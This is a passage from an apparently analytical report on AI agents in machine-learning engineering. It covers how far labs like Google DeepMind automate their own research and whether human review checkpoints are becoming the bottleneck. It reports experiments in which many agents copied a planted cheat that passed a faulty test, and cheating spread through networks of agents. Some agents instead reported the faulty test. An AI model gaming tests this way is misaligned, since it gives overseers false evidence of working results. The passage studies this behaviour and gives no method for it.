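Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A report that a test is faulty therefore needs to reach someone who can act on it before the release gate accepts the candidate.

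Models also differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. However, Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, in a different setting, found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company should test the model it plans to use in the kind of team where the model will work.

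Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and agents could not solve any of the faulty problems honestly, so cheating may spread less where honest work can pass. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

### How far AI laboratories have automated their own work

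Companies that build AI models have more reason and more skill than most to automate their own development. At Google, for example, AI wrote 25% of new code in 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

But AI can write most of the code without running the whole process. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the laboratory's AI research. It found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

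The Russian technology site iXBT gives more of the report's figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The share of code changes that Google DeepMind's staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. The other 88% or so needed human input, and a person checked every change before release. People also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

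The 88% includes changes to which a person contributed very little, so it doesn't show how much of the work people did. Another measure in the report, which combines 92 tests of the models' abilities, rose about 30% faster after 1 April 2026 than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Google DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend result to more investment and computing power.

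Google's leaders have since described a larger effect. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, reports that DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called self-improvement a major factor in the quality and pace of the laboratory's recent releases. He did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he said people would continue to oversee it. Google's chief executive said in an interview, covered by Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*, that staff submitted 30% more code changes and reversed about a third fewer in the four weeks after Argon's launch.

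These statements may be consistent with the October report. AI can speed up many tasks without measurably speeding up research as a whole, and its effect may have grown since September. But Google hasn't published a measurement of any such growth, and four weeks is too short to reveal faults that take months to appear.

### Whether people will become the main delay

As agents get faster, waiting for people takes up a larger share of each round. Suppose an agent's work takes two days and a reviewer takes one day to respond at each of A-MLE's four checkpoints, so the round takes six days. If a faster agent does the same work in one day, the round still takes five days, and the share spent waiting rises from 67% to 80%.

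Gao and colleagues' experience supports this argument. They attribute most of the gain in throughput to the agent moving from one step to the next without an engineer handing over the work, rather than to automating any single step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar problem in science, where checking AI-generated ideas is becoming the bottleneck. Staff at leading laboratories told the firm Gladstone AI in interviews that they expected full self-improvement to begin within three to 12 months, according to iXBT.

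Google DeepMind's two measurements fit very different forecasts and are too few to show which is more likely. If the share of fully delegated changes keeps rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, people will contribute to some changes for another eight years. If it keeps growing by the same proportion every five months, agents could handle nearly all changes alone in about two years.

The case for keeping human checkpoints is that people can know things the metrics leave out. In Vaid's experiments, every honest program failed the gate and every successful cheat passed it. Faster testing would only have let more cheats through. Several agents noticed that the test was wrong, but somebody with authority had to correct it. The lender's candidate model that learned from hidden defaults poses the same problem.

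But people don't supply that knowledge merely by approving proposals. A reviewer who spends a few minutes confirming an agent's statistics adds little that software couldn't. Early users of the Ranking Engineer Agent produced five proposals in the time one used to take. If the number of reviewers doesn't grow too, each proposal gets less attention, as happened to code changes at the company that He and colleagues studied.

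A company could remove some checkpoints and strengthen others. Software can check that a training run finished, that the code matches the plan and that the agent can reproduce its result. People should approve the measure of success, the limits on live tests and any change that affects customers in a new way. They also need time to investigate when an agent reports that a test is wrong.

Those approvals slow the cycle more when results arrive quickly. YouTube can learn something about a new version within days, so a four-day wait for approval might halve the number of live tests it can run in sequence. The lender waits 12 months for repayment results, and four days of human review would add about 1% to that wait.
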